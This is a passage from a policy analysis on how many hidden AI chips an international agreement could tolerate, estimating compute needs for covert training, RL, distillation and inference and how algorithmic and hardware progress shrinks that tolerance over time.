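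At the 40 per cent utilisation that suits ordinary training, the formula would predict that 10 H100e could finish Xiaomi's RL in 90 days, but the bill implies about 480, nearly 50 times as many. The run would also fall below MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, although it made the model much better at programming. An agreement meant to restrict RL would do better to set the limit in chip-hours. Even then, B shouldn't treat 480 chips as a true minimum, because a team that wasted less time could use fewer.

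### How far further training can go

The American company Cursor did extensive further training on an open model, Kimi K2.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how the company trained it on more code and then applied RL to realistic programming tasks. Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, started from the same Kimi weights. It matched the leading closed models Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on two coding tests, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*.

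The Decoder reports that 85 per cent of the compute for Cursor's model went to the additional training and RL. If the other 15 per cent was the original training of Kimi K2.5, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as the original training did. At the same ratio, further training of a base model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would take another 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Doing that in 90 days would require about 5,500 H100e at 40 per cent utilisation, compared with 3,200 to train a 10^25 FLOP model from scratch. At 10 per cent utilisation, it would require 22,000.

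How much compute a cheat saves by starting with a finished model therefore depends on how compute is divided between pre-training and RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training (2026)* estimates that, for small models, the best share for RL rises from about 20 per cent of compute at 50 million parameters to 28 per cent at 680 million. A project that skipped pre-training would save at least 72 per cent of the compute at those sizes, but only 15 per cent with Cursor's division. If the RL share keeps rising as models grow, taking someone else's model will save proportionally less.

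Further training can also improve a given base model only so much. Cursor announced in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. It evidently expects a new base to bring more improvement than further training of the old one. Cursor's success is also in programming, where tests can score an attempt automatically, so it doesn't show that a few thousand chips could make an open model superhuman at everything.

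This is only partly reassuring for a halt, though, because a covert project could choose which skill to improve, and programming is among the most useful skills for AI research. Xiaomi has also published its RL environments and training software, so a covert team would not have to build its own.

### The cost of distillation

Distillation is cheaper still. A developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains a weaker one to imitate them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Training a model of 32 billion parameters on them takes

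6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP,

which one eight-chip server could do in about three days. The distilled model of that size scored 94 per cent on the mathematics test MATH, against R1's 97, and 62 per cent on the science test GPQA Diamond, against 72.

Larger efforts don't need many more chips. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Counting only computation, training a model with 42 billion active parameters on that many tokens would take about 8 H100e for 90 days, but memory would be the constraint. Storing a trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes 2 terabytes, which fills 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, and training needs several times as much memory.

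If the tolerance for unaccounted compute were based on what distillation requires, no country could keep its hidden stock low enough. The argument against basing it on distillation is that the student model rarely outperforms its teacher. Epoch AI treats distillation mainly as a way to catch up, and guesses that it could reduce a tenfold compute disadvantage several-fold without eliminating it. Performance also falls as the student gets smaller, and one distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 34 per cent on GPQA Diamond. Distilled models may do well on the tests their makers had in mind but worse elsewhere, and developers probably still need to do their own RL to get good reasoning across many kinds of task.

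Under a halt, distillation alone can't take a cheat far beyond the models that existed when the agreement began. Distillation is more useful under Plan A, because the public models keep improving and a covert laboratory can learn from each new one. The laboratory can therefore stay close behind the lawful developers and could use its scarce compute to close the remaining gap. The owners of the strongest models can make this harder by limiting who may use them, even if no one finds the hidden chips.

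### Experiments cost more than the final run

A developer's best-known training run is usually a small part of what it spends on compute. Before that run, researchers test ideas at various sizes, generate artificial data and train models that nobody outside the company will see. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on compute for research and development (R&D) with the estimated cost of their final training runs. The last column of the table converts the spending at $2.50 per chip-hour.

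| Company | R&D compute spending in about a year | Share for final runs | H100s that the total would rent for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 228,000 |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | 9,900 |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | 6,400 |

The shares are rough estimates. One video model accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's training total, and Denain and Wu could only guess its cost to within a factor of ten. Excluding the family that model belongs to, MiniMax's share would be about 12 per cent.

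If a covert project also had to find its own methods, B could tolerate several times as many unaccounted-for chips. For a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP, adding experiments in the same proportion as MiniMax would raise the number of chips needed from 3,200 H100e to about 14,000, and OpenAI's proportion would raise it to about 33,000.

Relying on this would be rash, because a project that already knows what works can skip most of the experiments. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor can learn from publications, rumours and the behaviour of released models, so they expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies. A government with leading laboratories on its own territory could recruit their staff, so B should assume that A's covert project knows current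 methods.

More worryingly, the experiments themselves could make the agreement ineffective. A covert laboratory might discover how to train the same model with a tenth of the compute. It could do so without breaking any limit on the size of a run, and every later run would need only a tenth of the chips. The 6,000 chips missing from A's accounts would support a research programme about the size of MiniMax's for as long as the chips lasted. MiniMax's programme did not overtake the frontier, but a covert programme of that size would have a better chance under a halt because the frontier would not be advancing.

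### What TasteVal adds

How much a laboratory learns from a given number of chips depends on how well it chooses its experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended research problems to measure this skill, which they call experimental research taste. The problems covered subjects such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. A human or AI researcher proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer ran the experiments for all of them. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours of computing, spread over no more than 120 hours.

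Twenty-four experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind tried the problems, with at least two on each. The best attempt on each problem became the standard, which was therefore higher than any one expert's average. If that attempt needed 40 chip-hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

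The multiplier shortens an experimental programme but doesn't reduce the number of chips in the same way, because Jaffe and Sherburn measured experiments done one after another on a single chip. If the result carried over to a covert laboratory, a year of experiments directed by excellent humans would take about five months with Opus 5.5 directing them. The confidence interval runs from less than three months to more than ten.

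The trend may matter more than the score. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the new rate into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the estimated chance that better research judgement alone could set off runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation, but it is relevant to covert projects, because a project that can't add to its hidden stock of chips would have to rely on better judgement instead of more hardware.

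The result calls for caution, partly because the problems run on one chip and return a clear score in minutes, while frontier research often uses large clusters and lacks a reliable measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four problems are too few for a firm conclusion. They also classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a truly new component. The human experts didn't produce one either, so this is little evidence that AIs are worse researchers than people. It does suggest that problems of this size may not require the kind of discovery that would upset an agreement.

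Progress looks slower by another of their measures. The quality of a model's final result, regardless of how much compute it used, has doubled every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration, although recent models reach a good result much sooner.

The small size of the experiments is a problem for an agreement. The 16 chips that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored could make 864 attempts of 40 hours each in 90 days. If important discoveries can come from work on that scale, no limit on unmonitored chips will prevent them. Epoch AI gives reason to doubt that such small experiments are enough. Researchers often need a lot of compute to check whether a method works at larger sizes. Some of the most valuable innovations also bring greater gains the more compute a developer uses, so a small laboratory could find such a method and not recognise its value.

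### Running many copies of a model

A state that doesn't want to train a model could still run thousands of copies of an existing one to search for weaknesses in foreign computer systems or to do AI research. The number of copies depends on how many tokens a chip can generate each second. Developers seldom publish this figure for their largest models, but prices and training costs give a rough estimate.

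Cursor sells Composer 2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, for $2.50 per million tokens of output. If that price just covers the rent of an H100 at $2.50 an hour, the chip has to produce a million tokens an hour, or about 280 a second. Suppose that one working copy writes 50 tokens a second. Then

6,000 chips × 280 tokens a second ÷ 50 ≈ 34,000 copies,

all working around the clock. A more efficient operation, or a price with a large profit in it, would mean more copies per chip. Customers also pay separately for the text the model reads, which may cover some of the cost, so the true output could be lower.

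Data from Xiaomi's team can be used to check this estimate. Generating the attempts for its larger model took about 455,000 chip-hours, or 43.8 per cent of the RL chip-hours. Those 30 steps produced 96 billion tokens, or about 60 tokens per chip each second. At that rate, A's 6,000 chips would run about 7,000 copies. The lower figure comes from very long tasks in which the model had to wait for tools and tests, so it may be closer to what an automated hacker or researcher would achieve. Both estimates are uncertain by at least a factor of a few.

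A more direct calculation is possible for research. Jaffe and Sherburn paid an average of $282 per attempt with Opus 5.5, which covered both the AI's own work and the experiments. At $2.50 an hour, this equals about 113 chip-hours, assuming that Anthropic doesn't sell its models below cost. A stock of 1,000 H100e could make about 19,000 such attempts in 90 days. The human attempts cost $9,123 each, so 19,000 of them would have cost about $170 million. However, Opus 5.5 is a closed model, so a covert project would have to steal it or wait for an equally good open model.

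The case for basing the tolerance on running models is that a state could do this without a training run, and harm could begin on the first day. A limit on training would have no effect on a state that had already stolen the model it wanted. Some agreements would also restrict how states use models. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that allows wide deployment of powerful models only after tests show that the risks are manageable.

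However, a large share of lawful chips already run models. State A has declared 400,000 chips, so the 6,000 missing ones would add only 1.5 per cent to the number of copies it could run. Unless inspectors know what the copies in declared data centres are doing, A has little need of hidden hardware, and finding the missing chips would barely reduce the danger.

The other problem is that the number of copies has no obvious danger point. A training run either passes 10^25 FLOP or doesn't, but nobody has shown that 5,000 automated hackers would defeat an agreement and 500 would not. The dangerous number depends on the model and on the defence. While development continues, defenders can use models several months ahead of the open ones in cyber skills. Under a halt, attacker and defender might have the same model, and the outcome would depend more on who could run more copies.

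### The activities compared

The table gives the smallest stock of chips for one version of each activity. The confidence column applies only to that estimate, not to the separate judgement of whether the activity would defeat a particular agreement.

| Activity | Smallest stock (H100e) | Duration | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch, 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 90 days | High |
| RL on a trillion-parameter model, as in *MiMo-V2.6* | 400–800 | 90 days | Medium: converted from a cost |
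| Heavy further training, in the proportion reported for Composer 2.5 | 5,500–22,000 | 90 days | Low: assumes the size of the base model |
| Distillation into a model of 32 billion parameters | 8 | 3 days | Medium |
| Research programme the size of MiniMax's | 5,400–10,700 | 1 year | Medium: converted from a cost |
| 19,000 small research attempts by an AI like Opus 5.5 | 1,000 | 90 days | Low: based on retail prices |
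| 1,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model | 180–830 | As long as they run | Low: throughput inferred |

Distillation needs by far the least compute of any entry, but it seldom gives a cheat anything that the rest of the world lacks. The least-compute rule applies only to activities that would defeat the agreement, so negotiators can leave distillation out of the calculation for most purposes. RL on a large open model is much harder to leave out, because under a halt it could produce the most capable model in the world for some kinds of work, with about a sixth of the chips that training from scratch needs.

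### A strict tolerance or an uncovered danger

Suppose A and B accept this and set the tolerance at 400 H100e. That is 0.1 per cent of the chips A declared, so a 1 per cent error in B's estimate would be ten times the tolerance. Searching for the hardware directly wouldn't help much, since MIRI's team is unsure whether anyone could find a site of 1,000 chips. Neither government could check the rule it had signed, and each could accuse the other of breaking it at any time. To try to enforce it, inspectors would have to monitor the small clusters that universities and companies are using to train models for Cantonese.

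If they set the tolerance at 3,000 H100e instead, B has a better chance of enforcing it, though still not a good one. But A could then hide that much compute without breaking the rule, and use it to repeat Xiaomi's RL run about every two weeks. Baker and colleagues accept a similar gap by leaving smaller activities out of their study. That is reasonable for an agreement about the largest models, but for a halt meant to last decades, it leaves open what may be the easiest way to break the halt.

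Almost all the activities that need little compute start from a strong model, so negotiators can also close the gap by limiting access to such models. If the parties guard the weights of their best models and stop releasing new ones openly, a covert project has to start with an older model and do more of the work itself. This raises the smallest dangerous stock towards the figure for training from scratch. These measures don't affect models that people have already downloaded. An agreement signed in December 2026 would have to assume that every covert project has a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and one signed a year later would probably have to assume a better model.

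## How better algorithms and chips lower the tolerance

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation, so a hidden stock of chips can become dangerous over time even if it doesn't grow. In 2026, the 6,000 chips missing from A's accounts would take about 48 days to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in 16 days in 2027 and in just over 5 days in 2028.

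Under a fixed limit in FLOP, developers can train more capable models as algorithms improve. A run of 10^25 FLOP will always take 3,200 H100e for 90 days, but after two years of threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency, it will produce a model that would have taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. To keep the same models out of reach, the parties have to lower the activity limit, and the tolerance falls with it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects controlling AI through compute to become infeasible if efficiency keeps improving, for example once a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

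### How fast training methods improve

Researchers express gains in algorithmic efficiency as a yearly factor, g. If a result took 10^25 FLOP last year and 2 × 10^24 this year, g is 5. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because better training data count towards the gain too.

The simplest way to measure g is to choose a test score, find each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and draw a line through them. Few models have both a known score and a known amount of training compute, so some researchers instead fit a statistical model to a large collection at once. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) took this approach and became the standard reference. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), it analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023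 and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. That is a roughly threefold reduction each year, or 22,000-fold over the whole period.

The estimate covers only pre-training, and its statistical model wrongly assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho accepts that correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. Estimates from other methods are still similar to the original. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates with halving times between six and eight months, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates growth of about 3.5-fold a year.

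More recent models suggest a faster rate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) fits trend lines to models released between 2023 and 2025, showing how the training compute needed to reach each level of a common test index fell over time. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. For example, the Chinese model Qwen2.5-72B took about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, equivalent to running 2,500 H100e for 90 days. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B, also Chinese, performed better with about a tenth of the compute.

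A critic objected that the lines depended on two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which later developers could easily beat. Scher removed both and still got 16-fold for the median and 44-fold for the average, and the critic withdrew that point. The slopes of the individual lines still range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. Ho's estimate, which includes post-training, is tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

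The rate that applies to a covert project depends on what it is trying to build. Scher measured catching up, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Later developers know that the goal is achievable, and they can train on the earlier model's answers. A covert project that wants to match the public models of 2026 has both advantages, so a rate of 10 or 20 seems reasonable. If it wants to go beyond every existing model, it has no better model to train on, and the catch-up rate is probably too high. Negotiators who worry mainly about superintelligence therefore have less reason to use the highest estimates, although nobody has good measurements of the rate for capabilities that no model has reached.

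### Gains that appear only at large scale

To find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain, Gundlach and colleagues replaced newer components with older ones in small language models, trained them, and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same performance. Most of the newer components had saved less than half the compute. All the changes together made a modern network 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network language researchers used before Transformers. Even including published estimates for improvements they couldn't test, such as better data, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

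They found most of the missing gain by training networks of several sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. If that trend continued to the scale of typical training runs in 2023, the switch to Transformers would account for a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which also matters more in large runs, would multiply that gain by another 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed 3,360-fold total on a logarithmic scale.

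This reconstruction relies on extrapolating from experiments that used less than 10^18 FLOP each to runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which are more than 10,000 times larger. It also stops in 2023 and leaves out the reinforcement learning that has driven much of the progress since. Ho finds the argument plausible but thinks that better data also explain a large part of the gain, partly because models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

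If large gains need large runs, a covert project with few chips should benefit less from new methods than a leading company does. But the small runs in these experiments are far smaller than those of a covert project that could threaten an agreement. One H100e performs 10^16 operations in 25 seconds, while the 16 chips in MIRI's limit would reach 10^22 in 18 days. At the scale such a project needs, it would get most of the advantage of Transformers, which it can use without having to discover anything itself.

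The finding is more relevant to future inventions. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for a company's run of 10^27 FLOP on a million chips tenfold, but cuts the compute for a covert project's run of 10^25 FLOP only threefold. The covert project's g would then be lower than the published figure, and it would keep falling as the number of covert chips fell. The tolerance would still decline, but more slowly each year.

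A small laboratory may also miss a good idea whose benefits appear only in large models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving method that researchers introduced in 2019 and tested mainly on small models. It seemed to bring little benefit until models grew large enough for memory to become a bottleneck. Layer normalisation, by contrast, helped both small and large networks. A covert laboratory working alone might have discarded multi-query attention, but one that reads published papers would not need to test it.

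It is less clear that a shortage of compute would stop researchers from having such ideas. Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute that went into developing each. He concluded that caps on compute alone, even as strict as eight H100s, are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute may slow it substantially. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Barnett estimated how much compute innovations took to develop, while Gundlach's team estimated how useful they are. Researchers with eight chips might find many useful improvements and still miss the most important one, but a treaty shouldn't depend on that.

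### Wider access and a higher frontier

Developers can use an efficiency gain to reach the same capability with less compute or to get more capability from the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress both ways. Both happen at once. CNAS, an American think tank, expects rising costs to leave only a few companies at the frontier, while better algorithms and hardware quickly make previously leading capabilities affordable to many others.

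This is partly reassuring for an agreement that allows development to continue. A covert project with 10,000 H100e might be able to reproduce last year's best model, but the largest known data centre could use the same methods with 150 times as much compute. Shared methods don't change that ratio, so a relative tolerance like Plan A's doesn't shrink merely because everyone's methods improve. However, Plan A also needs an absolute tolerance, which does shrink.

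Under a halt, lawful developers can't use better methods in large training runs, so the legal frontier stays roughly where it was. A covert project can use them, so it benefits far more than anyone else, and the tolerance falls as fast as the methods improve.

### When the tolerance meets the detection floor

If methods improve by the same factor every year, the number of chips needed for a given capability after t years is

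N(t) = N0 ÷ g^t,

where N0 is the number needed when the agreement begins. The tolerance has to stay just below N(t). It reaches the detection floor, F, after

t = ln(N0 ÷ F) ÷ ln g

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. From then on, a hidden stock can be dangerous and still be too small to find.

Suppose the parties want to prevent a covert repeat of the largest known training run, which would take 161,000 H100e for 90 days, and can find hidden facilities of 10,000 H100e or more. The tolerance starts at 16.1 times this detection floor, and ln 16.1 is about 2.78. With a threefold annual gain, the tolerance falls to the floor in 2.78 ÷ 1.10, or about 2.5 years. With a tenfold annual gain, it takes 2.78 ÷ 2.30, or about 1.2 years. The last column of the table shows when 16 chips, MIRI's limit for an unmonitored site, would be enough for the same capability.

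| Yearly gain (g) | Where the figure comes from | H100e needed after one year | Years until 10,000 H100e | Years until 16 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Low end for Ho and colleagues' 2024 study | 107,000 | 6.9 | 23 |
| 2 | Low end for Epoch AI and Scher | 80,500 | 4.0 | 13 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 53,700 | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| 10 | Best guess in Epoch AI's 2026 essay | 16,100 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
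| 20 | Overall view of Scher | 8,050 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| 50 | High end for Epoch AI | 3,220 | 0.7 | 2.4 |

The last column is the least reliable, because its figures depend on the trend continuing through a 10,000-fold reduction and leave out the memory a model needs. The column before it is also uncertain. For an agreement that began in December 2026, Ho's 80 per cent interval for the crossing runs from August 2027 to December 2030. Negotiators could not responsibly plan only for a single date in the middle of that range.

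Better detection only modestly delays the point at which the tolerance falls to the detection floor. Halving the floor to 5,000 H100e postpones this crossing by ln 2 ÷ ln g years, which is seven and a half months at a threefold annual gain and under four months at a tenfold gain. Reducing the floor tenfold, to 1,000 H100e, would postpone it by 2.1 years at the threefold gain and one year at the tenfold gain. Raising the starting tolerance, N0, by some factor delays the crossing as much as lowering the floor by that factor, and reducing N0 brings it forward by the same amount. If the parties want to prevent runs of 10^26 FLOP, N0 is about 32,000 H100e, and a tenfold annual gain lowers the tolerance to the original floor of 10,000 in six months. For runs of 10^25 FLOP, the tolerance is below that floor from the first day.

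Changing g has a much larger effect. Slowing progress from tenfold to threefold a year roughly doubles the time available, and slowing it to 1.5-fold multiplies the time by almost six. An agreement meant to last for decades therefore needs some way to slow improvements in methods, however good its inspectors are.

### Faster and more efficient chips

The formula measures hardware in H100e, so faster chips don't change its result, but they reduce the number of physical chips a covert project needs. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per chip in the leading AI supercomputers rose 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. After three more years at that rate, about 2,400 new chips would do the work of 10,000 H100s, so smugglers would have to move only a quarter as many. A treaty that set its tolerance as a fixed number of chips would become four times as lenient over the same period.

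Energy efficiency affects the other side of the comparison. Inspectors look for hidden data centres partly by their electricity use and cooling equipment, so the floor is really an amount of power. Koopmanschap and Barten put it at about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100e. Pilz and colleagues found that computing performance per watt improved 1.34-fold a year, almost entirely because of better chips. After three years, the same 10 megawatts would support about 24,000 H100e. If the smallest power use that inspectors can notice stays the same, the detection floor rises in H100e while the tolerance falls. The crossing then comes after

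t = ln(N0 ÷ F) ÷ (ln g + ln 1.34)

years. That is 2.0 years instead of 2.5 at a threefold gain, and 1.1 instead of 1.2 at a tenfold gain.

However, a covert project benefits from better chips only if it can get them. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock stays as it was when tracking began, and hardware progress no longer helps the project. In the threefold case, good tracking is worth about six months, in addition to keeping the stock from growing. Leaks also become more serious over time. A thousand stolen H100s would add 1,000 H100e, but a thousand chips three years further along the trend would add about 4,000.

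A falling tolerance could eventually make secret chip factories practical too. Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. If a dangerous model needed much less compute, a simpler factory might be enough. They expect such a factory to remain larger and easier to find than the data centre it would supply, so hidden data centres would still become too hard to find before hidden factories did.

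### Restricting research to protect the tolerance

MIRI's draft agreement tries to slow g directly by banning research that makes general AI more capable or makes the rules harder to verify. Under the formula, such a ban would have to limit improvement in methods to about 12 per cent a year for the tolerance in the example to stay above the floor for 25 years, while the slowest rate in the table is 50 per cent.

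Barnett thinks some restriction on research is probably necessary if governments want to restrain AI for more than a few months. Inspectors could keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Relatively few people can now advance the frontier, so a government that recruited the best of them into a secret programme might find their absence hard to explain. The restrictions could also be narrow enough to let work on medical or other specialised systems continue.

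Barnett acknowledges that this could fail in several ways. Researchers might move to a country that refuses to cooperate. Governments may not let foreign inspectors into classified research programmes, and a government with no such programme would still have to convince its rivals that it had none. A mistake would also be permanent, because inspectors can't make people forget a method the way they can dismantle an illegal data centre. Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, but thinks governments could repair the subversion of chip monitoring.

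A research ban also doesn't stop the people who most need to be stopped, because a covert laboratory will continue its own research with its own staff and hidden chips. But the ban can deprive the laboratory of papers by thousands of lawful researchers, which would otherwise spare it most of the work. This is a large benefit if one laboratory progresses much more slowly than the whole field. Gundlach's results suggest that it would, but Barnett's earlier catalogue suggests that it might not.

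Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement debated a milder measure that would let some research continue but restrict its publication. Its proponent compared it to the secrecy the United States has imposed on military radar since the Second World War. Under the proposal, only researchers with security clearance would have access to advanced methods, and Chinese officials would always be present in American laboratories, as American officials would be in Chinese ones. The project replied that such rules would have some benefits but would restrict speech and make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems were safe.

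Another reader pointed out more specifically that, with officials from both countries in the laboratories, both governments would learn about any extremely efficient algorithm and could run it in secret. The proponent largely accepted this but defended the measure as a way to gain time. For setting the tolerance, that defence is reasonable only if the main concern is ordinary criminals and small states, because governments are the parties most able to hide chips, and this arrangement would also make them the best informed about such algorithms.

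### Publishing methods and growing by scale

Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach. Its supervisors favour larger training runs over new algorithms, and developers publish their methods. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, argues that publication also weakens the incentive to look for better algorithms, because a company that found one would immediately have to share it with its competitors.

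The supplement gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects under three arrangements. If nearly everything is public, about 67 per cent would leak. The rest is largely material that is hard to pass on, such as huge training datasets. If researchers work inside a secure perimeter but can go home, they would carry many ideas out in their heads, and about 47 per cent would leak. If they have to live on the site and can't communicate with anyone outside, the figure falls to about 14 per cent.

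The formula can include these shares if we assume that the leaked share applies to progress on a logarithmic scale and that the covert project discovers nothing itself. If the project learns a share p of the progress, the time to the crossing is the earlier result divided by p. The table again uses a starting number 16.1 times the floor.

| Yearly gain among lawful developers | Everything leaks | 67% leaks | 47% leaks | 14% leaks |
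|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 years | 1.8 years | 2.6 years | 8.6 years |
| 3 | 2.5 years | 3.8 years | 5.4 years | 18 years |
| 1.5 | 6.9 years | 10 years | 15 years | 49 years |

Slowing progress to 1.5-fold a year and publishing the results gives about ten years, longer than the strictest secrecy gives if progress is tenfold a year. That supports Plan A's choice, especially since its team considers near-perfect secrecy incredibly difficult. The choice would be bad if the supervisors failed to slow progress, because publication would then give a covert project most of a tenfold gain every year. The team knowingly accepts some of this risk because it considers poor regulation a greater danger than covert projects and expects public scrutiny to improve regulation.

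The plan is weakest where it relies on supervisors to hold back algorithms. One critic imagines an Indian company that publishes a paper about a dataset meant to make its model more pleasant to use. The Indian regulator approves it. Academics then notice that the model also seems subtly smarter, although standard tests don't show it. The paper is too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. American officials would have to decide whether this was forbidden progress while handling complaints about every other country's models. If Ho is right that much of the recent gain comes from data, ambiguous cases like this would be common.

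Other critics point out that people could apply published methods to models they have already downloaded, and that a company might still profit from a discovery by being the first to use it. Publication is also hard to undo, while a government that begins with secrecy can still publish later.

### When AI systems do the research

Both approaches assume that people do most of the research. Barnett warns that restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could replace them. Inspectors can't interview a model running on a hidden server or notice it leaving a job, as they could with a person. A model that took 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run, although its experiments would need more.

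Economists of AI describe the effect on g with a quantity called the returns to research, r. Doubling all the research done so far makes training 2^r times as efficient. If r is above 1, progress can accelerate by itself, as AI systems improve the methods, the better methods produce more or better AI systems, and each round takes less time. Some published estimates of r are above 1 and others are below it. In Epoch AI's essay, Ho explains that many of them assume a threefold yearly gain, so they would be several times higher if the true gain were tenfold. But the estimates also count as returns to research some gains that may have come from larger training runs, and correcting for that would lower them.

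Ho leans towards thinking that a lack of compute would slow automated research, but gives about a 15 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in one year. At that rate, the tolerance in the example would fall to the detection floor after about 88 days, and by the end of the year two H100s would in principle be enough. No inspection system could adapt in that time, so an agreement would have to prevent this kind of automated research.

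A covert project would have less compute for experiments than a leading company, which should slow it down. Larsen reports the Plan A team's best guess that a tenfold cut in research compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5 to 8. He attributes most of the uncertainty to not knowing the current rate of progress. That uncertainty also affects estimates of how soon the tolerance reaches the floor and how well a shortage of chips protects against automated research.

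### Writing the decline into a treaty

An agreement needs a way to lower its tolerance over time, or the tolerance will stay fixed like the IAEA's significant quantities, which the agency has kept for over four decades despite criticism. A fixed schedule is the easiest method to write down. The parties could set the tolerance at 161,000 H100e and divide it by three each year, giving 53,700 after one year and 17,900 after two. They would know the rules in advance and would not have to reopen the negotiations.

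Any error in the assumed rate compounds in the schedule each year. If the true gain is tenfold a year, the safe number after two years is 1,610, and the treaty would allow 11 times that many. The safe number would be about 71,600 if the true gain is 1.5-fold a year, and inspectors would be searching for stocks a quarter of the size that matters.

Periodic reviews can correct such errors, but they have to be frequent because the safe number falls by a factor of g each year. To keep the figure from rising to more than double the safe number, the parties would have to meet every seven and a half months if the annual gain is threefold, and every three and a half months if it is tenfold. They could meet less often if they set each new figure low enough to still be safe at the end of the coming period. With annual reviews and a tenfold gain, that means starting at 16,100 H100e, barely above the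 floor, instead of 161,000.

Reviews also give companies and governments a chance to delay changes to the limit. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate that by the end of 2028 between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. As more companies come under a fixed limit, more of them will lobby to raise it, while better methods give governments a reason to lower it. If a change requires unanimity, one government can keep an outdated limit in force by refusing to agree.

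A third possibility is a trigger, which would automatically lower the tolerance when measured efficiency passes a set point. A trigger works better than a schedule when g is uncertain, because it responds to actual changes in efficiency. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a similar mechanism for automated AI research. If such research exceeds a threshold, incentives would shift resources towards spreading the benefits of AI or making the research safer.

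Efficiency is hard to measure accurately enough for a trigger to rely on. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Ho notes that this pair, taken literally, implies a fivefold gain every month, which compounds to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, a year. A trigger based on two such models would have reduced the tolerance to less than one chip. To avoid this problem, inspectors could train a small reference model to the same score every year, using the best methods they knew of, and record how much compute it took. But this test wouldn't capture gains that appear only at scale or come from methods kept secret from the inspectors. Barnett also doubts that governments will recognise a point of no return before they pass it, and advises them to act early instead of waiting for clear signals.

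The best schedule would probably tighten by default, with a trigger that can speed it up. The parties could assume a tenfold yearly gain at first and slow the schedule only if both sides agreed that the evidence supported a lower rate. Under MIRI's draft, an emergency tightening lapses unless the executive council approves it. If tightening were the default instead, a government trying to obstruct the process could only keep the stricter limit in place.

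A schedule also lets the parties calculate at the outset when the tolerance will reach the detection floor. In the example, this would happen about 14 months after the agreement began. The parties could write that date into the agreement and commit to having better detection, tighter control of research or a different kind of limit in place by then.

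## One national total or a limit for each site

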